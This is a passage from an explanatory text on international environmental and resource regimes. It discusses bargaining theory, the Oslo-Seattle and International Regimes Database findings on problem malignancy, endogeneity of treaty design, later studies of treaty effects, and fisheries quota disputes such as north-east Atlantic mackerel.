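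where g is the difference between the two deals, c₁ and c₂ are the states' yearly costs of going without one, and r is the rate at which they discount the future. In Fearon's example g is 1, each cost is 5 and r is 10 percent, which gives an average delay of one year. If r were 2 percent, the delay would be five years. Patience makes a deal easier to enforce, but it also makes good terms worth more and waiting less painful. A long future therefore helps enforcement and hardens bargaining.

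Fearon finds this kind of delay in trade talks. In the GATT round that ended in 1967, negotiators made the key concessions only when the American team's authority was about to expire. He reads the early nuclear arms race the same way. In 1955 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, wrote that the Soviet economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. By the time of the SALT I talks, satellites had made monitoring possible, and the two sides mainly disputed which missiles to count and how many each could keep.

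The Dulles memo fits Fearon's account, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that American officials didn't want an agreement. A government holding out for better terms behaves for years like one that wants no deal. The political scientist Matthew Evangelista concluded that most American officials preferred an unrestricted arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching.

The model also allows only two possible deals. Fearon concedes that if states can offer any compromise in between, bargaining theory gives no clear answer about whether patience causes delay. His evidence consists of broad comparisons. For example, he contrasts quick agreements on short-lived currency interventions with the decades-long dispute between Russia and Japan over the Kuril Islands. But territory differs from currency in many ways besides how long a settlement is likely to last.

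His point about which cases scholars get to see is stronger. Governments that think a deal would be unenforceable will not negotiate seriously, so most talks that do take place are ones where cheating looked manageable. Researchers who study only those talks will find much hard bargaining and little fear of cheating. This is another reason not to conclude from good compliance that enforcement is unimportant.

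### More than two players

Mitchell points out that even the distinction between coordination and collaboration is hard to apply to environmental problems with many parties and mixed motives, though it is clear in a two-player payoff table. Fearon sees a difficulty with two players as well, because most of the explanation depends on deciding what the states' preferences are, and the theory offers no guidance on that.

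A single trade negotiation can contain several games. Aggarwal and Dupont describe large economies as being in a prisoner's dilemma, partly because their tariffs can push down the world price of what they import. Small economies cannot do this, and their situation is closer to the game of chicken, in which joint defection is the worst outcome for everyone, so each player will give way if it is sure that the other won't. A weaker threat of retaliation may therefore be enough to restrain a small economy than a large one, and classifying the whole negotiation as one game would hide this difference.

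## What did the Oslo-Seattle study find?

Game theory predicts which problems should be hard to solve, but testing the prediction requires comparing real regimes. Miles and colleagues did this in the Oslo-Seattle Project, named after the cities where most of them worked. Of the 14 regimes they studied, 12 dealt with the environment or natural resources, one with satellite communication, and one with the spread of nuclear weapons.

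Fourteen cases are too few for statistics, so where a regime had distinct components or changed sharply, the researchers counted each part or period as a separate case. That gave them 44 cases, of which 37 were usable for studying effectiveness.

Team members wrote a case study of each regime and then turned their findings into ratings, including the malignancy score from 1 to 4. Frantzi explains in *Theoretical perspectives on international environmental regime effectiveness* that they rated effectiveness on two scales. The first, from 0 to 4, measured how much behaviour had changed compared with the no-regime outcome. The second, from 1 to 3, measured how far the regime had gone towards solving the problem, with the collective optimum at the top. They then converted both to a scale from 0 to 1. Breitmeier and colleagues give the averages as 0.66 for behavioural change and 0.46 for problem-solving,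 which is the stricter standard.

### The core model

In the project's core model, a regime's effectiveness depends on the type of problem it faces and on its problem-solving capacity. Each factor can affect effectiveness directly, or indirectly through the "level of collaboration", meaning which functions, such as monitoring, the members place under joint control.

The earlier lake example shows both routes. A state that has promised to treat its waste water still saves money by leaving its plant switched off, so malignancy harms the regime directly. The state also has a reason to refuse joint inspections. Without them, its neighbours can't tell who is cheating and may stop running their own plants, so malignancy also harms the regime indirectly, by lowering the level of collaboration. High capacity has the opposite effect. For example, a skilled chair might persuade the reluctant state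 to admit inspectors, or a powerful neighbour might offer it something in return.

The researchers drew hypotheses from this model. The main one about benign and malign problems was that the more malign a problem is, the less successful the regime will be at solving it.

### Which regimes worked?

The book's summary sorts 13 of the regimes into three groups.

| Group | Regimes |
|---|---|
| Effective | Dumping in the North Sea; sea dumping of low-level radioactive waste; Pacific tuna; the ozone layer |
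| Mixed | Land-based pollution of the North Sea; long-range air pollution in Europe; satellite telecommunication; North Pacific salmon |
| Ineffective | The Mediterranean Action Plan; oil pollution from ships; trade in endangered species; whaling; Antarctic marine life |

The fourteenth regime is nuclear non-proliferation. The summary does not place it in a group, and Miles and colleagues put its chapter between those on the last mixed regime and the first ineffective one.

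These labels cover whole regimes over decades, so they hide a lot of change. The regime for oil pollution from ships counts as ineffective, although compliance became almost perfect once governments required separate ballast tanks. This is one reason to split regimes into periods before comparing them.

### The end of dumping in the North Sea

Countries around the North Sea used to dump industrial waste and sewage sludge from ships. In 1972 they signed the Oslo Convention, which came into force two years later. For more than a decade they used it to regulate dumping without ending it. The British government was happy with that, and in January 1987 a minister told Parliament that the convention was a "highly effective" framework (Hansard, 1987).

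In June of that year the Nordic countries proposed stopping the dumping of industrial waste and sewage sludge by the end of 1991. Britain was one of four countries that did not support the proposal. In a written answer that November, the British government said it took too little account of the scientific evidence (Hansard, 1987).

Yet the ministers who met at the North Sea conference in November 1987 agreed to stop dumping industrial waste in the North Sea after the end of 1989, two years before the Nordic deadline. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1989), a country could still dump a particular waste if it showed that the waste did no harm. The country had to show this to the Oslo Commission, the convention's joint body.

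That exception shifted the burden of proof. Britain had resisted the Nordic proposal by pointing to the evidence, which in effect asked critics to show that dumping caused harm. Under the new rule, a country that wanted to dump had to show that it would cause no harm, so scientific doubt now counted against dumping.

The other practices took longer to end, according to *Assessment of the environmental impact of dumping of wastes at sea* (2010), by OSPAR, the commission that succeeded the Oslo Commission. Governments stopped burning chemical waste at sea by the end of 1991 and dumping industrial waste in the rest of the convention's area by the end of 1995. They kept dumping sewage sludge until 1998, seven years beyond the date the Nordic countries had wanted. Today, ships in the area may dump little except dredged material, inert material and fish waste.

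Skjaerseth (1992), in *Towards the end of dumping in the North sea*, argues that this regime succeeded partly because the problem was benign from the outset compared with pollution from land, and became more so over time, both politically and intellectually. He also credits leadership, changes in the institutions and the North Sea conferences with helping to overcome the least enthusiastic states. He also wrote the chapter on dumping in the 2002 book.

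The regime for land-based pollution did only moderately well, although it involved the same sea as the dumping regime and largely the same governments. One likely reason is that a government can stop dumping by refusing to license the ships, but to reduce pollution from land it has to change what factories, farms and towns do. Comparing these two regimes gives better evidence that the problem itself matters than comparing, say, whales and satellites, where almost everything differs.

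It is less clear how much of the success is due to the Oslo Convention. Ministers took the main decisions at the North Sea conferences, and governments then carried them out under the convention. The regime's estimated effect is large if the conferences are treated as part of it, but smaller if they are treated as a sign of rising public concern that would have ended dumping anyway, because the estimated no-regime outcome is then higher.

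### The Mediterranean Action Plan

The Mediterranean governments adopted their plan in 1975, under the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP), and signed its legal part, the Barcelona Convention, in 1976. The members now include rival neighbours such as Greece and Turkey, and Israel and Syria. Getting them into one agreement was an achievement in itself, and a diplomatic incident between Greece and Turkey caused tension in the talks.

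Frantzi summarises the political scientist Peter Haas's explanation, which credits a network of scientists. Haas found that the countries where marine scientists had the most influence became the plan's strongest supporters. France's dominance in the region can't fully explain the plan's support, which held and even grew as French influence declined. The negotiations also ended in a compromise, so the rich northern countries didn't simply impose their terms on the south.

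The research programme went well. It began with seven pilot projects and spread expertise and technology to laboratories around the sea. UNEP steered most of the resources to the countries that needed them most, many of which had few trained scientists and little equipment.

Regulation was much weaker. Scientists had established at early meetings that the most important sources of pollution were on land, and in 1980 governments signed a protocol on them. It listed substances for countries to ban or strictly limit, but set no specific emission limits or deadlines. A separate action programme introduced more specific limits and deadlines in 1997. Governments adopted a protocol on offshore oil and gas in 1994, but it was still not in force when Frantzi wrote. She reports that observers blamed the oil industry's influence on governments.

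In 1976 the Mediterranean countries agreed to ban the dumping of substances on a "black list" and to require permits for those on a "grey list". In 1995 they adopted a stricter version that would prohibit all dumping apart from a few materials such as dredged mud and fish waste. The North Sea countries ended up with roughly the same rule, but UNEP lists the Mediterranean version as not yet in force.

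So the parties cooperated readily on research, where each could gain from better knowledge while giving up little, and hesitated when they had to restrain their own industries. That fits the idea that one regime can contain a fairly benign problem and a much more malign one. But the Mediterranean countries were also poorer on average than those around the North Sea, and many started with less scientific and administrative capacity. Because the two cases differ in several ways, we cannot tell from comparing them how much of the failure was due to malignancy.

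Levy and Downs, with their co-authors, judged this regime very differently. Frantzi (2008), in *What determines the institutional performance of environmental regimes?*, finds that the regime succeeded when it was created but that its later institutional performance was inadequate. Much of the disagreement comes from the period examined and the standard applied. The early diplomacy and science will impress a scholar, but the plan's progress toward the collective optimum will not.

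### What were the odds of success?

Across all the cases, the ratings varied in the direction the core model predicted. Regimes did worse on malign and poorly understood problems, and better when they had high capacity. In his concluding chapter, Underdal summarized the difference by comparing the best and worst circumstances.

| Problem | Capacity | Odds of significant or major behavioural change | Chance |
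|---|---|---|---|
| Non-malign and fairly well understood | High | 19 to 1 | 95% |
| Malign and highly uncertain | Low | 1 to 8 | 11% |

Three things change between the two rows, so these figures do not isolate the effect of malignancy. The odds must also be estimates from a statistical model. To observe 19 successes for every failure, the team would have needed at least 20 non-malign cases, but raters judged more than half of the 37 cases malign, which leaves fewer than 20.

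Breitmeier and colleagues found that malignancy alone was only weakly associated with failure, which they had not expected. But malignancy combined with high uncertainty had a sharply negative effect on both behaviour and problem-solving, and they call the combination "lethal" for problem-solving. Malignancy did much less harm where the parties understood the problem well.

One plausible reason for this is that good evidence makes it harder for a government that is reluctant to act to use scientific doubt as an excuse. Another is that it lets governments see what each would gain from a deal, which makes it easier to compensate any that would lose. The statistics do not establish either mechanism, but the argument over North Sea dumping fits the first. Britain objected on scientific grounds, but under the exception that ministers agreed on in 1987, scientific doubt became a reason to stop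 dumping.

Knowledge alone is not enough, as the long dispute over salt in the Rhine showed.

### How did regimes succeed against malign problems?

Miles and colleagues found that, on the whole, the regimes did better than their model predicted. The 2011 reanalysis found something similar for changes over time. Of the model's wrong predictions for the Oslo-Seattle cases, 75 to 80 percent were too pessimistic, though there were only a few wrong predictions.

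Part of the explanation may be that the model treats cooperation mainly as combining conflicting interests into a joint decision. It leaves little room for governments to learn or to come to follow a rule by habit. But raters who were generous about what a regime had achieved would produce the same result, and the data cannot easily distinguish between these explanations.

The study also suggests that the power of the pushers was one factor that helped. Underdal distinguished power over the activity from power in the negotiations, and he relied mainly on the first. In an agreement on shipping, for instance, a country with a large share of the world's fleet has power over the activity, while a country with many allies has power in the negotiations. Pushers had the advantage in 42 percent of the cases.

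The power of pushers, the parties pressing for cooperation, helped mainly when the problem was malign. This makes sense because parties to a benign problem already want to cooperate and hardly need pushing. In a malign problem, pushers can act first, offer payments, or put those who stay out at a disadvantage.

Voting rules mattered in a similar way. Most of the regimes decided by consensus or unanimity, which gives every laggard a veto, and only 12 percent of the cases had majority voting. In a 2008 study of the same data, Underdal found that switching from consensus to a qualified majority improved effectiveness mainly, and perhaps only, where the pushers held more power, since majority voting does little for pushers who cannot assemble a majority.

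A good understanding of the problem was part of nearly every route to success. Breitmeier and colleagues found in 2011 that regimes changed behaviour on malign problems where this understanding was combined with either powerful pushers or strong institutions, and that the route to solving such problems included all three. Regimes can also improve knowledge themselves. Those in the Oslo-Seattle study averaged 0.82 for this on the 0-to-1 scale, higher than their scores for changing behaviour or solving problems. A regime may therefore have a better chance of reducing uncertainty than of changing what its members want. Even so, the Mediterranean countries spent years on joint research before they agreed on specific limits.

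### The limits of 37 cases

Mitchell calls Underdal's comparison of the cases "pathbreaking". Scholars had mostly relied on single case studies and game theory, and neither method could convincingly show which institutional arrangements worked better. But 37 cases are far too few to give precise odds. The odds figures use only three features, but these combine in eight ways, which leaves fewer than five cases per combination on average. The figures describe only the two most extreme combinations.

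The 37 cases are not fully independent either, because they come from 14 regimes. Two periods of the same regime usually share most of their members, their history and the sea or species at issue. Statistical tests that treat the cases as separate observations will make the findings look firmer than they are.

Another difficulty is that the people who wrote the case studies also supplied the ratings. Miles wrote five of the fourteen case chapters, none of them about a regime in the ineffective group. Andresen wrote or co-wrote the chapters on three of the five ineffective regimes. They may have studied different kinds of regime, but one may also have been a stricter judge than the other. Frantzi points out that the numbers still rest on qualitative case studies and on estimates of what would have happened without the regime.

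Case selection may matter most for the finding about malignancy. The team chose regimes for variety and did not sample at random from all the problems that states face. Every case also had a regime, as in the Tübingen research, so malignancy may look less harmful than it is. The finding that malignancy was not decisive by itself is weak evidence about the chances of setting up a regime.

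## How much of regime effectiveness does problem structure explain?

The Oslo-Seattle team showed that regimes tended to do worse on malign problems, but its 37 cases were too few to tell how much of the difference was due to malignancy. Breitmeier and colleagues ran the same tests on those cases and on the larger International Regimes Database. They found that malignancy makes regimes somewhat less effective, but explains less of their success than the theory implies. Some of its effect may be hidden, because governments write different treaties for different problems.

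### A larger database

The database covers 23 environmental regimes. The Oslo-Seattle list includes several of them, such as whaling and the ozone layer, but not others, such as climate change and desertification. A German-American team designed the database, and 46 specialists did the coding, according to the University of Giessen's *International Regimes Database* page.

Like the Oslo-Seattle team, the designers divided regimes into smaller units, which they called elements. Under the *International Regimes Database (IRD) Data Protocol* (Breitmeier, Levy and colleagues, 1996), part of a regime is a separate component if it has its own legal text and, for instance, deals with a different source of the problem. The European acid rain regime has separate protocols for sulphur, nitrogen oxides and volatile organic compounds. Coders also split a regime into periods at a "watershed", such as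 a major change in its principles or its leading states.

The 23 regimes yielded 92 elements. Two experts, usually a political scientist and a lawyer, independently coded 80 of them, and one expert coded the other 12, for a total of 172 codings. These provide less evidence than 172 separate cases would, because two experts coding the same element describe the same events.

One of the two ratings behind the database's malignancy score measures how strong an incentive the parties had to disobey the rules "even after the regime was put in place". A regime with good inspectors and stiff penalties leaves its members less reason to cheat, so it could get a low malignancy score because it worked. The data would then exaggerate the harm that malignancy does.

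Breitmeier and his co-authors took two measures of success from the database, compliance and problem change (how much the problem improved or worsened). According to the guide to their data files, *The International Regimes Database*, they multiplied each by a rating of how much the regime had caused the result, so a regime gets no credit for members that would have complied anyway. The database has no equivalent of the collective optimum, so its standard is easier to meet than the Oslo-Seattle one.

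The problems in the database are also less malign on average, scoring 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.72 in the Oslo-Seattle cases. Coders from the two projects gave similar ratings to the regimes that both covered, so the gap probably comes from which regimes each project chose.

### How strong is the link with malignancy?

A correlation measures how closely two things vary together, from −1 (one always falls as the other rises) through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. A partial correlation measures this after removing the effect of a third factor. Malign problems might also tend to be poorly understood, and a plain correlation between malignancy and effectiveness would then include harm caused by uncertainty. Breitmeier and colleagues controlled for the other main variables one at a time and averaged the results.

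| Data and measure of success | Malignancy | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Oslo-Seattle, behavioural change | −0.11 | −0.36 |
| Oslo-Seattle, problem-solving | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| Database, compliance | −0.27 | −0.30 |
| Database, problem change | −0.31 | −0.20 |

All eight figures are negative, as the theory predicts. Uncertainty has the stronger link in three of the four rows. (The article prints a range of −0.02 to −0.09 for the first malignancy figure, which cannot be right if the average is −0.11, but the link is weak either way.)

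Squaring a partial correlation gives the share of the remaining variation that a factor accounts for. For malignancy, that share is about 1 percent in the Oslo-Seattle data and 7 to 10 percent in the database. These figures come closest to measuring how much malignancy explains, but they are probably too low because careless or inconsistent ratings weaken correlations. The database figures could also be too high if raters gave successful regimes low malignancy scores because those regimes had removed the incentive to cheat.

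The two collections disagree less than they appear to in the table. With about 32 cases, a correlation has to reach roughly 0.35 to be statistically significant at the usual level, meaning chance alone would produce one that large less than one time in twenty. The database's −0.31 is well within the margin of error around −0.12, which runs from about −0.45 to 0.25. The malignancy correlations in the database are significant, but Breitmeier and his co-authors advise caution in comparing significance between the two collections because of the double coding.

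### What happens when all the variables compete?

Next, the researchers sorted outcomes into high and low and used logistic regression to estimate how much each factor multiplies the odds of a high outcome, holding the other factors constant.

In the database, the odds of high compliance were about 0.14 times as large for poorly understood problems as for well-understood ones. For example, odds of 6 to 1 (an 86 percent chance) would fall to slightly worse than even (45 percent). Each step up a three-step malignancy scale multiplied the odds by 0.95, which is almost no change. But the margin of error runs from about 0.4 to 2.2, so the true effect could be large in either direction.

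Across both collections, the article reports nine estimates for malignancy by itself. Eight are negative, and none is statistically significant. The estimates reuse the same cases, so the eight negative results are much weaker evidence than they would be if they came from separate tests.

Malignancy matters more when combined with uncertainty. When the researchers averaged the two into one score, each step up in that score cut the odds of progress on problems in the database by 58 to 78 percent, and all four estimates were significant. An average cannot show whether the two together do more harm than the sum of their separate effects. To test this, the researchers looked at whether knowledge reduced the harm from malignancy, as it had in the Oslo-Seattle cases. In the database, knowledge reduced the harm to problem change, but more weakly than in those cases, and did not reduce the harm to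 compliance.

The factor most consistently linked to success in the database was a feature of the regimes themselves, how "deep and dense" (demanding and detailed) their rules were. Each step up a three-step scale of depth and density multiplied the odds of high compliance by at least four. This fits poorly with the argument of Downs and his co-authors, who would expect states to break demanding rules more often. Their argument fits better with the finding that high compliance went with smaller contributions to solving the problem. Legally binding rules also went with smaller contributions, perhaps because governments hesitate to bind themselves to anything demanding. The original analysis of the database concluded that neither the enforcement school nor the managerial school could explain the pattern of compliance.

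### Which combinations lead to success?

Regression estimates what each factor adds on average, but a factor may matter only in combination with others. To look for such combinations, Breitmeier and colleagues used the sociologist Charles Ragin's method of qualitative comparative analysis. The researcher codes every condition as yes or no, lists the combinations that occur, notes which ones go with success, and drops any condition that makes no difference.

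If regimes with good knowledge and powerful pushers succeed under both majority voting and a consensus rule, the voting rule can be dropped from the explanation, leaving good knowledge and powerful pushers as one path to success. Other regimes may succeed through a different combination of conditions, which an average effect would hide.

Good knowledge of the problem was part of every path to high effectiveness in the database, and of all but one in the Oslo-Seattle data. It was less important in explaining failure, because many of the paths to failure in the database involved problems that people understood well. One of these paths shows that a regime can fail even when the problem is well understood and not malign, if decisions require consensus and the laggards have more power than the pushers.

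The database provides little evidence about how regimes succeed against malign problems. Only ten or eleven malign cases were usable, and the analysis found no path to success among them. One may still exist, since a path had to match a minimum number of cases to count. The paths reported for malign problems therefore come from the Oslo-Seattle data, where they are based on about twenty cases. The researchers acknowledge that the results are also sensitive to where they set the cutoffs, because the method codes every variable as yes or no.

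The finding about knowledge is the firmest in the comparison because it appears in both collections and with every method. Its cause is less certain. Governments that already want to solve a problem are more likely to pay for research on it, so good knowledge may partly be a sign of willing governments.

### When do powerful pushers help?

The two collections seemed to give conflicting results on power. In the Oslo-Seattle data, a power advantage for the pushers had an average partial correlation of 0.40 with behavioural change, the strongest of the main factors. In the database, the equivalent figure for compliance was −0.17, seeming to suggest that powerful advocates made compliance worse.

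Breitmeier and his co-authors resolved part of the conflict by separating cases according to how far interests clashed.

| Pushers' advantage correlated with | Interests clash most | Interests largely converge |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 0.53 | −0.14 |
| Problem change | 0.09 | −0.51 |

Where interests clashed most, having powerful pushers was associated with better compliance, much as in the Oslo-Seattle study, but had almost no association with whether the problem improved. Where interests converged, pushers' power was associated with less progress, the only one of the four correlations that the article marks as significant.

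Breitmeier and his colleagues don't explain why the pattern reverses when malignancy is measured by incentives to defect. One possible explanation follows from Fearon's distinction between bargaining and enforcement. Power may help a state get its preferred terms accepted when governments want different things, but it does less to stop members from cheating on terms they have accepted.

It could also be a fluke. Splitting a small sample produces unstable correlations, and Breitmeier alone coded the distribution of power in the database, specially for this article. Coders disagreed more about power than about malignancy. In about 70 percent of the disagreements between the two collections, the pushers were coded as being in a stronger position in the database. The claim that pushers matter most on malign problems therefore needs qualifying, because the support for it comes from conflicts of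 interest and may not extend to temptations to cheat.

### Where the models fail

The Oslo-Seattle core model, which predicts success from the type of problem and the capacity to solve it, did poorly at predicting problem change in the database. An adapted version sorted only 63 percent of cases correctly into high and low, compared with about half for a coin toss. On a measure of fit that runs from 0 to 1, it scored 0.045. The test favored the model, because the researchers ran it on the same cases they had used to fit it and, as *The International Regimes Database* indicates, left out middling cases, which should have made the sorting easier.

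It did better on compliance, with 73 percent correct, and 87 percent when the depth of the rules replaced one of its variables. This difference makes sense because whether states obey a rule depends heavily on their incentives, while the recovery of a fish stock also depends on things like the weather and the biology of the fish.

Breitmeier and his co-authors then compared successive periods of the same regime, using a version of the model with one extra variable for each collection. The model predicted most of the improvements, including 80 percent of those in compliance in the database, but also many that never occurred. None of the declines it predicted took place, and it missed every decline that did. Declines occurred in only one of the four comparisons, problem change in the database, so this failure may rest on few cases.

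It is still a serious gap, because a theory of malign problems ought to help predict when cooperation will fail. The gap may be due partly to the data. Coders rate incentives once for each period between watersheds, so if a rising price slowly made cheating more attractive, their ratings would not show it. Most wrong predictions were too pessimistic in the Oslo-Seattle data, but about two thirds were too optimistic in the database. This difference weakens any general claim that regimes do better than theory predicts.

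### The problem also shapes the treaty

All these tests treat the problem and the regime as separate causes of success. Mitchell disputes this, arguing that governments design treaties to suit the problem. Economists call it endogeneity when one supposed cause depends on another.

His example compares the ozone treaty with the treaty on trade in endangered species. A small number of factories made the chemicals that destroy ozone, while millions of people could smuggle an animal skin or a rare plant, so the wildlife treaty was much harder to enforce. But governments knew about this difference when they wrote the two treaties, and it influenced which enforcement measures they included and how much they let companies and campaign groups help with monitoring. If the ozone treaty changed behaviour more, the cause could be its design, the small number of factories, or both.

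An invented example shows how much this can distort a comparison. Suppose there are 100 treaties on malign problems and 100 on benign ones. Governments know that malign problems need enforcement, so they usually include it in those treaties and seldom in the others.

| | With enforcement | Without enforcement | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Malign** | 40 of 80 succeed (50%) | 4 of 20 succeed (20%) | 44% |
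| **Benign** | 16 of 20 succeed (80%) | 48 of 80 succeed (60%) | 64% |
| **All** | 56% | 52% | 54% |

In the totals, enforcement seems to add 4 percentage points, but it adds 20 or 30 among treaties that address the same type of problem. Malignancy seems to subtract 20 points, but it subtracts 30 or 40 among treaties of the same design. The totals understate both effects because the hardest problems get the strongest treaties, just as a drug can look useless if doctors give it only to their sickest patients.

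Here a researcher could recover the true figures by comparing treaties within each row and column. But if every malign problem had enforcement and no benign one did, there would be nothing to compare. Mitchell calls this extreme case perfect endogeneity. The problem would dictate the design, and the treaty would have no independent influence, as some realists believe. Mitchell thinks this is unlikely because it would mean that negotiators never make real choices. He expects them to choose from a limited range of workable designs.

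The bias can also run the other way. Governments may write weak rules for malign problems because they can't agree on anything stronger, as Downs and his co-authors would expect. Malignancy would then reduce effectiveness partly by weakening the rules, and a regression that holds the depth of rules constant would leave that part out of its estimate for malignancy. The strong results for deep and dense rules are also open to doubt, since governments may write demanding rules mainly where they already intend to act.

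### Comparing like with like

Mitchell's remedy is to compare treaties on similar problems, such as tuna fishing. States have negotiated more than 50 multilateral fisheries agreements since 1950. A researcher could narrow these to agreements on the high seas, and then to those on related species that similar fleets catch for the same world market. For the remaining differences, he suggests rough measures: stock assessments for knowledge, world prices for the temptation to overfish, fleet size for each state's power, and average vessel size for technology.

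Such a comparison would also show how much freedom negotiators have. The tuna agreements variously use catch quotas, minimum sizes, closed seasons and limits on fishing effort, some binding and some not, so the problem evidently doesn't determine the type of rule. But if all of them had a scientific committee, an agreement without one was probably never a realistic option, and it would make more sense to compare different kinds of committee.

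Studying similar cases also allows a more precise definition of success. If a regime for a depleted fish stock works, catches should first fall below what they would otherwise have been, then rise above that level as the fish recover. A researcher who counted only reductions in catches would mistake the later rise for failure.

Because this remedy holds the problem constant, it cannot measure how much the problem matters. Governments can use it to learn which rules work for tuna, but finding out whether tuna is harder to manage than sulphur still requires broad comparisons like those in the two databases, despite their faults.

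### What have later studies found?

More recent research relies less on expert ratings and more on statistics about what countries did. The largest example is a 2022 review in which Steven Hoffman and colleagues gathered 224 quantitative studies of treaties' effects and pooled the results of the 82 better ones. Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, reports that only treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security had no measurable effect overall.

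Outside trade and finance, enforcement was the only design feature associated with better results; procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency showed no such association. Treaties also seemed to achieve less when more countries had negotiated them, and the effects were larger when researchers measured them from signing instead of ratification.

This seems to contradict the two databases, whose coders often credited regimes with a real effect. In the International Regimes Database, for example, states met or exceeded the rules in 80 instances, and coders thought the regime had a large influence in 52 of them. Experts may be too generous to regimes they have spent years studying. But the review's finding on the environment is based on just five environmental treaties, according to Down To Earth's *More harm than good*. The review's title is also stronger than Poirier and Hoffman's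 own statement that many treaties outside trade either have not worked or have had too little rigorous study to tell.

The success of trade treaties doesn't fit a simple scale from benign to malign. Downs and his co-authors model trade as a textbook case of temptation to cheat, yet it is the one area where treaties reliably work. One explanation is that retaliation is easier to target in trade. A state can raise its tariffs against a single cheater, whereas a state that retaliates by no longer cutting its sulphur emissions also hurts the neighbours that complied. If so, the type of problem still matters, but its effect depends on how easily victims can retaliate as well as how strong the temptation is.

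The review did not grade how malign each problem was, so Mitchell's objection also applies to its advice on enforcement. Governments that accept penalties may be the ones that already mean to comply. Selection can also work the other way. The review linked the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child to more harmful effects than any other treaty, including more child labour. Poirier and Hoffman suggest repressive governments may sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards, knowing that little will happen if they break them.

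*Stronger institutional performance correlates with ecological effectiveness* (2025), a newer study of six environmental bodies, does more to account for selection. After allowing for which countries take part, it finds less fine-particle air pollution in recipient countries where the bodies perform better. This is encouraging, but most of these bodies fund projects in poorer countries, and governments have little reason to resist such help. The estimates for low, medium and high performance also do not differ significantly from one another.

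In *When Do Aspirational Goals Matter*, Benveniste, Moravcsik and Oppenheimer (2025) examine nearly 700 environmental agreements to see whether ambitious targets with no legal force, like the 1.5°C limit in the Paris climate agreement, change what governments do. Eight groups of related treaties contained such goals, and the goals could have influenced policy in only two, those on European acid rain and the ozone layer. Even there, they mostly encouraged governments that were already willing and had little apparent effect on reluctant ones. When reluctant governments did act, Benveniste and colleagues attribute this to changes in domestic policy, new scientific results, and outside inducements or pressure.

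## Why do fisheries agreements struggle, and when do they work?

Almost every fishing state would rather have a large stock than a ruined one, but states often ruin shared stocks together. Fisheries are Mitchell's near-textbook case of a collaboration problem, for three reasons. Once one fleet lands a cod, no other fleet can catch it. It is hard to check what a trawler catches at night far from land. And on the high seas, beyond the 200-mile zones that coastal states control, a country that hasn't signed an agreement can send ships to fish a stock that others have been conserving.

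### Two fleets and one stock

Suppose countries A and B share a stock of 750 tonnes at the start of the season. If they leave S tonnes in the water, then before the next season the stock grows by

**Growth = S × (1 − S ÷ 1,000)**

A small stock produces few young, and a crowded one runs short of food, so growth peaks in between. Growth reaches 250 tonnes a year when the fleets leave 500 tonnes of fish, and each fleet can then take 125 tonnes a year forever. If they left only 100 tonnes each year, the stock would grow by 90, and each fleet could take 45.

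If A takes an extra 200 tonnes in one season while B keeps to its share, 300 tonnes remain, which grow to 510. To leave 500 again, the two fleets can catch only 10 tonnes between them the next season.

| Catch over two seasons | A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep to their shares | 250 | 250 | 500 |
| A takes 200 extra in the first season | 330 | 130 | 460 |

Catching the extra 200 tonnes reduces next season's fish by 240 tonnes, but A bears only half of that loss. A therefore gains 80 tonnes overall, while the group loses 40. A country that owned the whole stock would bear the full loss, so it would leave the extra fish in the sea. With five equal fleets, A would bear only a fifth of the loss, or 48 tonnes, and would be more tempted to take the extra fish.

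A also gains nothing by holding back when B overfishes. Overfishing gives A an extra 200 tonnes now and reduces next season's stock by 320 tonnes, of which A's half is 160. But if both overfish, they leave only 100 tonnes in the water, and if they keep fishing the stock down to that level, each catches 45 tonnes a year. By the fourth season each has caught 460 tonnes, compared with 500 if both had held back, and both fall further behind every year after that.

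Retaliation is awkward because B can only punish A by fishing harder, which also reduces B's own future catch. Newcomers make the problem worse. A third fleet outside the agreement finds 750 tonnes of fish if A and B have been careful and 190 if they haven't, so their restraint gives it more reason to start fishing there.

### How regional organisations set quotas

Governments manage many shared stocks through regional fisheries management organisations, five of which deal with tuna. Typically, scientists estimate the size of the stock and recommend how much to catch. The members then agree on a total catch and divide it into national quotas, and each government polices its own ships. Under a 1995 United Nations agreement, states that want to fish in an organisation's area must join it or follow its rules, but the agreement binds only the states that have accepted it.

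Many of these bodies need consensus to set a catch limit, while others allow majority votes but let outvoted members opt out. The North-East Atlantic Fisheries Commission (NEAFC), which regulates fishing on the region's high seas, can adopt catch limits by a two-thirds majority. A member that objects within 50 days is not bound, and if three of the six members object, the limit binds nobody.

The best-known quarrel over an opt-out was in the north-west Atlantic, where the regional fisheries organisation set a 1995 limit of 27,000 tonnes for Greenland halibut and gave the European Union 3,400 of it. The EU legally opted out by objecting and set itself a quota of 18,630 tonnes. Canada then seized a Spanish trawler on the high seas, probably illegally. Within weeks, the two sides agreed on a larger European share and an observer on every ship.

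The case for opt-outs is that some states would never join without them, and an organisation can do even less if a major fishing nation stays out. But the member that a limit would restrain most has the most reason to opt out.

### The mackerel dispute

Six parties claim north-east Atlantic mackerel as a coastal stock: Iceland, the Faroe Islands, Norway, the United Kingdom, Greenland and the EU (Jonassen 2026, *North Atlantic Mackerel Catch Advice More Than Doubles*). Russia fishes it too, mostly on the high seas. The International Council for the Exploration of the Sea (ICES) provides the scientific advice.

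Iceland caught almost no mackerel until the fish spread into its waters. Its landings then rose from 4,222 tonnes in 2006 to 112,286 tonnes in 2008, according to ICES's *Mackerel (Scomber scombrus) in subareas 1-8 and 14* (2025). Iceland wanted a share that reflected where the mackerel now fed, while the countries that had always fished them pointed to their past catches. Neither principle is obviously wrong, and governments have declared their own quotas since 2010 without a deal that covers everyone.

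| Year | Scientific advice (tonnes) | Sum of declared quotas | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 550,948 | 998,000 | 1,023,779 |
| 2022 | 794,920 | 1,188,227 | 1,046,702 |
| 2024 | 739,386 | 990,582 | 897,701 |
| 2025 | 576,958 | 760,714 | 755,143 (estimate) |

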